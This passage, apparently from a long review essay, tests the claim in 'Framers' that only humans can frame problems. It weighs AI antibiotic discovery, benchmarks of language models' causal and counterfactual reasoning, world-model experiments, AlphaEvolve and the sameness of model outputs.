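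De Véricourt calls this "a success of human framing". Researchers usually look for molecules that resemble known antibiotics, he says, whereas the MIT team asked only whether a molecule kills bacteria. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who helped lead the project, also gave people much of the credit. "It's not the machine that invented the molecule," she said in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Takes On Antibiotic Resistance*. People chose the question, the compounds and the criteria. They also worked out afterwards how halicin kills bacteria, which the network had no information about.

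But de Véricourt also says that machines "can't generalize far beyond the data". Barzilay disagrees, saying in Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026) that the model can "generalize to totally unseen classes of chemistry".

Stokes and colleagues measured how new halicin was by its structural similarity to known molecules, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored about 0.37 against the closest training molecule and 0.21 against the closest antibiotic, metronidazole. But *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin, like metronidazole and another existing antibiotic, has a nitro group on a five-membered ring. The network had therefore been trained on one part of halicin, although the molecule as a whole was unfamiliar.

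A second search gives better evidence that the network generalizes. After retraining it on their new laboratory results, the team used it to rank more than 107 million molecules in four days. They selected 23 with high scores and a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic, and eight of these worked against at least one species of bacteria. But in a library of about 10,000 compounds very unlike the training data, none of the 200 highest-ranked worked, though the network had rated all of them as unlikely to work. Stokes and colleagues warn that the network's accuracy falls as new molecules become less like those it was trained on.

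So the disagreement depends partly on what "far" means. The network generalized well beyond a few thousand examples, further than de Véricourt allowed when he told Haufe New Management that algorithms are "locked into" their data. But it could make only one kind of prediction about one kind of object, whereas Cukier's cook reasons from butter on a stove to zinc in a furnace.

### Antibiotics that AI designed

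The halicin network could only score molecules already on a list, but later AI systems propose new ones. In 2025 James Collins, who had led the halicin project with Barzilay, and his MIT team used generative models to design compounds against gonorrhoea and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a frequent cause of hospital infections. Nature reports that one method repeatedly modified chemical fragments, while another extended them atom by atom. Together they produced several million candidates. Filtering reduced these to fewer than 5,000, of which only 90 seemed feasible to make. A firm managed to make 22, and six of those worked.

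These results partly support Cukier's complaint about half a trillion options, because most of the designs were useless in practice. But developers can build the missing constraint into the software. Jonathan Stokes, now at McMaster University, and his colleagues created SyntheMol-RL, which assembles molecules from chemical building blocks and reactions, so that each design comes with a way to make it. A second model predicts the molecules' properties, and SyntheMol-RL learns from those predictions.

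César de la Fuente's group at the University of Pennsylvania uses a system called ApexGO to design peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The researchers give it a starting peptide, goals and rules, and reject designs that look unworkable. They have made and tested about 100 peptides, about 86 percent of which worked against at least one pathogen.

AI has also helped to find causes. Stokes's group used a program from Barzilay's laboratory to find out how a new compound, enterololin, harms bacteria. The program predicts which proteins a molecule will bind to, and experiments on mutant bacteria quickly confirmed its prediction. People asked the question and ran the experiments, but the causal hypothesis came from the program.

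None of this work has yet produced a new drug for patients. That is a fair reason to doubt the headlines about AI and antibiotics, but drugs also fail for many reasons unrelated to who framed the problem.

### From human involvement to machine incapacity

In all of these cases people chose the problem, and usually the goal, the data and the limits as well. De Véricourt is right that admiring headlines tend to leave this out. But the fact that people framed these problems doesn't show that a machine could not have done so.

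These particular systems could not have framed their own problems. The halicin network could only output a probability, so it could not suggest a different question. But its designers gave it that output because they wanted a tool for ranking molecules, so its narrowness is little evidence about a machine built for a broader task. The claim about the Wright brothers has a similar weakness, since nobody in 1903 had the data or the computers to try.

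A defender of the authors' claim can also easily make it impossible to refute. People build every machine, so the defender can always find a human choice somewhere in the machine's history and call that the frame. People would fail the same test. Meitner and Frisch got their liquid-drop model from other physicists, and nobody concludes that they couldn't frame.

The authors could reply that they are generalizing from experience, because they found a human mental model behind each AI success they examined. This is only weak evidence, because engineers at the time mostly built AI systems for problems they had already defined, so the authors would have found the same pattern whether or not machines could frame. A real test would be to give a system a problem that nobody has framed for it and compare its options with the ones people come up with.

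## How the claim stands after large language models

Cukier defended the argument again after large language models came into wide use. In the undated *Featured Interview with Kenneth Cukier*, AI and Faith, a group that brings religious voices into debates about technology, asked him whether people still had the advantage in causality, counterfactuals and constraints. He replied "Absolutely" and called those advantages "even clearer than ever". Language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, and Cukier takes this as a sign that they have no sense of causation and no constraints on what they imagine. He credits people when the models answer well, because the training text contains human mental models and the people who rate the answers supply the constraints.

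Hallucination is weak evidence about whether a model can reason about causes. A model that invents a court case has got a fact wrong, and a person with a poor memory can do the same while reasoning well. Cukier's defence is also hard to refute, because he counts a model's bad answers against it and its good answers in people's favour. And constraints on models no longer come only from human ratings. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses systems that write programs or mathematical proofs, which a computer can run or check without human judgement.

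Elsewhere Cukier gives machines more credit. In Digital Disruption's *Go All In on AI*, an interview from 2025 or later, he said that AI can "pierce the frontier of knowledge". His example is a Google system that could tell a patient's sex from a retina scan, which eye doctors had not known was possible. This fits *Framers* well enough, because the system found a pattern but did not explain it. But he also expects AI to reach valid conclusions that people cannot follow, and it will be harder to credit those to a human frame. In his next book, he looks for the human advantage in spirituality, which no benchmark can measure.

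Mayer-Schönberger now makes a different argument. In 2024 he and Urs Gasser published a book about the rules, norms and tools with which societies guide decisions. It opens with a 2002 mid-air collision over Germany, in which a Russian crew obeyed an overworked air traffic controller instead of the automatic warning system, which was right. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser still oppose handing ever more decisions to technology, but they say their concern is the principles behind a system's design, such as whether it strengthens people's ability to choose and learn, rather than technology being unfit. This position does not depend on machines being unable to frame.

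Cukier's position combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI models cannot reason about causes and alternatives. The second is that they owe their success to people and have no model of the world themselves. The third is that they cannot produce good new options or choose which problem to solve.

### Reasoning about causes and alternatives

Researchers often sort causal questions into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that is summarised in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025). The lowest level concerns associations, such as whether people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often. The middle level concerns interventions, such as whether taking away the lighters would help. The highest level concerns counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether a patient would have stayed healthy if she had never smoked. *Framers*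 uses "counterfactual" for both of the upper levels.

In a well-known early test, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 familiar tasks with the rules changed, much as Cukier imagined removing squares from a chessboard. One task was addition in unusual number bases. For example, 14 + 15 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9, because 4 + 5 makes one nine to carry and leaves zero. Another was judging whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the models had understood the new rule.

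The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so these results now mainly show how early language models performed.

The best recent comparison of language models with people is *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* by Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026). They asked more than 20 models to judge probabilities when two independent causes can produce the same effect, and compared the answers with those of 48 students. Suppose that rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, learning that it rained should make it seem less likely that the sprinkler was on, which psychologists call explaining away. If nobody has looked at the lawn, learning that it rained should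 not change how likely that seems.

People tend to explain away too little and to treat independent causes as related. Most of the models explained away much more strongly than the students did and treated the two causes as independent. They did so even when the researchers replaced meaningful words with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so they cannot simply have been recalling facts about the world. Irrelevant text in the question weakened the pattern in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. A year earlier, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) had tested four older models, two of which did not explain away at all.

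This does not show that the models reason better than the students. The questions leave out how common and how strong each cause is, so they have no single correct answer, and the students seem to have allowed for causes that nobody mentioned. The formula that Dettki and colleagues fitted to the answers shows why that matters. If the two causes are equally strong, it gives the probability of the effect as

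1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

where n is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Say that m is 0.8 and each cause is present half the time. This table shows how likely the sprinkler is, given a wet lawn:

| Chance of an unmentioned cause (b) | It did not rain | It rained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
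| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Someone who expects hidden causes should therefore explain away less. This justifies part of the students' reasoning, but not their habit of treating independent causes as linked. Most models relied more heavily on the stated causes than the students did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated them as almost the only causes. In the terms of *Framers*, these models reason well inside a frame they are given but rarely allow for what it leaves out.

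Models do worse on some other tests. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) reports that language models performed close to chance on CounterBench, a 2025 set of formal counterfactual questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test of 100 counterfactual claims, each of which is valid, invalid or conditional on something unstated. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92 percent of the time. It scored only 20 percent on the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 percent. Cukier's complaint that models produce an explosion of counterfactuals without limits fits the smaller models in this test, which mostly failed by inventing mechanisms, but GPT-5.2 failed by answering "conditional" too often.

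WhatIfBench is the test closest to what *Framers* means by counterfactual thinking. Wang, Du and colleagues built it in *The Illusion of What If* (2026) from 220 open questions, taken from sources such as a forum on alternative history and the *What If?* pages of the cartoon xkcd. A typical question is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. It has no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, grades the reasoning. It breaks each answer into claims and checks what share of the causal links between them the text supports. It also scores the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover.

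GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models scored between 52 and 56. All six supported their causal links better on questions about science and technology than on those about history and society. The most common fault in weak answers was a gap in the causal chain. Some weak answers also dropped the premise and reverted to the real world, which breaks the rule in *Framers* that an imagined world must stay consistent. This happened in 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30 to 39 percent of the other models'.

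Wang and colleagues report no scores for human answers, so these scores do not show that people are better. Few people could trace the consequences of a world without smartphones and leave no gaps. The first kind of grade also rewards spelling out each link, whether or not it is true. The grader did agree fairly well with human judges, with a correlation of 0.83 on the final score.

So the claim that models cannot reason about causes and alternatives is false as it stands. A weaker version is true, which is that the models in these tests fail to keep to a line of reasoning in long, open-ended questions, and their performance varies widely between kinds of test.

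### Borrowed success and models of the world

Cukier could accept all this and reply that the models are only repeating causal reasoning from their training text. Researchers can test this by training a network on data that contains no human explanations and checking whether it learns the cause.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which predict where a planet will be but don't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same law covers falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly.

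They then trained it a little further to predict forces, which should be easy for a network that already works in Newton's terms, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best matched those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not involve distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

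Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of those moments, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Because the masses stay the same within one solar system, a solver only had to notice that the number times the squared distance is constant. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data, so the right frame seems to have been available to them, but they did not use it. This is better evidence for Cukier than hallucination is, although the test covered only five solar systems.

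According to Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) in *From Kepler to Newton*, the result for the planet network depended heavily on its design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received and tested how accurately they could read various quantities from its internal activity.

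| Positions the network could see | Newton's forces | Kepler's ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network can therefore represent forces internally without being trained on physics texts. But it did so only when people limited it to two positions, and they chose two because they knew the form of Newton's law. *Framers* would call that a human constraint. The network given 100 positions made better predictions using ellipses, so nothing in its training favoured learning causes. Liu and colleagues also showed only that the network contained information about the forces. They did not test whether it could use that information on a new task, where Vafa and colleagues' network had failed.

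LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build machines that learn causal models. He defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine that has one can simulate actions before taking them and work back from a goal to a plan. He says a pure language model cannot do this, although some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them.

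LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, makes predictions about a simplified description of a scene instead of every detail. One part of the system learns what to leave out while another learns to predict what remains. He compares this with the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and ignores each molecule's position. His description is very close to the account of a frame in *Framers*. Yet he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He agrees with Cukier about what language models lack but treats it as an engineering problem, which he is working on himself.

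### New options and the choice of problem

*Framers* puts most weight on finding good options, and this part of its claim has held up worst. Mayer-Schönberger expected machines to find good options far too late, if at all. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

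People chose that problem and wrote the test that scored each program, so AlphaEvolve did not have to decide what was worth solving or what counted as success. Within those limits, it still produced a good option that nobody had given it, which the simple form of the claim rules out.

Many ideas are harder to score. LeCun points out that a computer can check programs and proofs, but that more often a person has to say which answers are good. Cukier argued earlier that a computer can list endless alternatives but struggles to pick out the useful ones. His argument is therefore most plausible where no automatic test exists, as with many of the decisions in *Framers*. Kennedy, for example, could not test a blockade before choosing it.

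Cukier gives an example from his own workplace of people questioning the problem itself. He told Digital Disruption that colleagues at *The Economist* first saw generative AI as a way to produce more, as every other media company did. They then decided that readers valued the paper for giving them less, and used AI to write short summaries of articles. He calls this a reframing. The example shows that people can still reframe a problem well, but nobody seems to have asked a model the same question.

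### When every model gives the same answer

A model that produces good options may still be bad for frame pluralism if it gives everyone the same ones. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and compared how different models answered such questions. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

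Consulting a second language model may then add as little as a second Ann would in the example of Ann and Bob. One metaphor is weak evidence for this, since many people would also compare time to a river, and models that choose similar words might still suggest different ways to resolve a missile crisis. But the risk matters for the book's advice that team members should each frame a problem alone before anyone shares a view. If they all ask a chatbot first, they may end up with the same frame without having spoken to one another.
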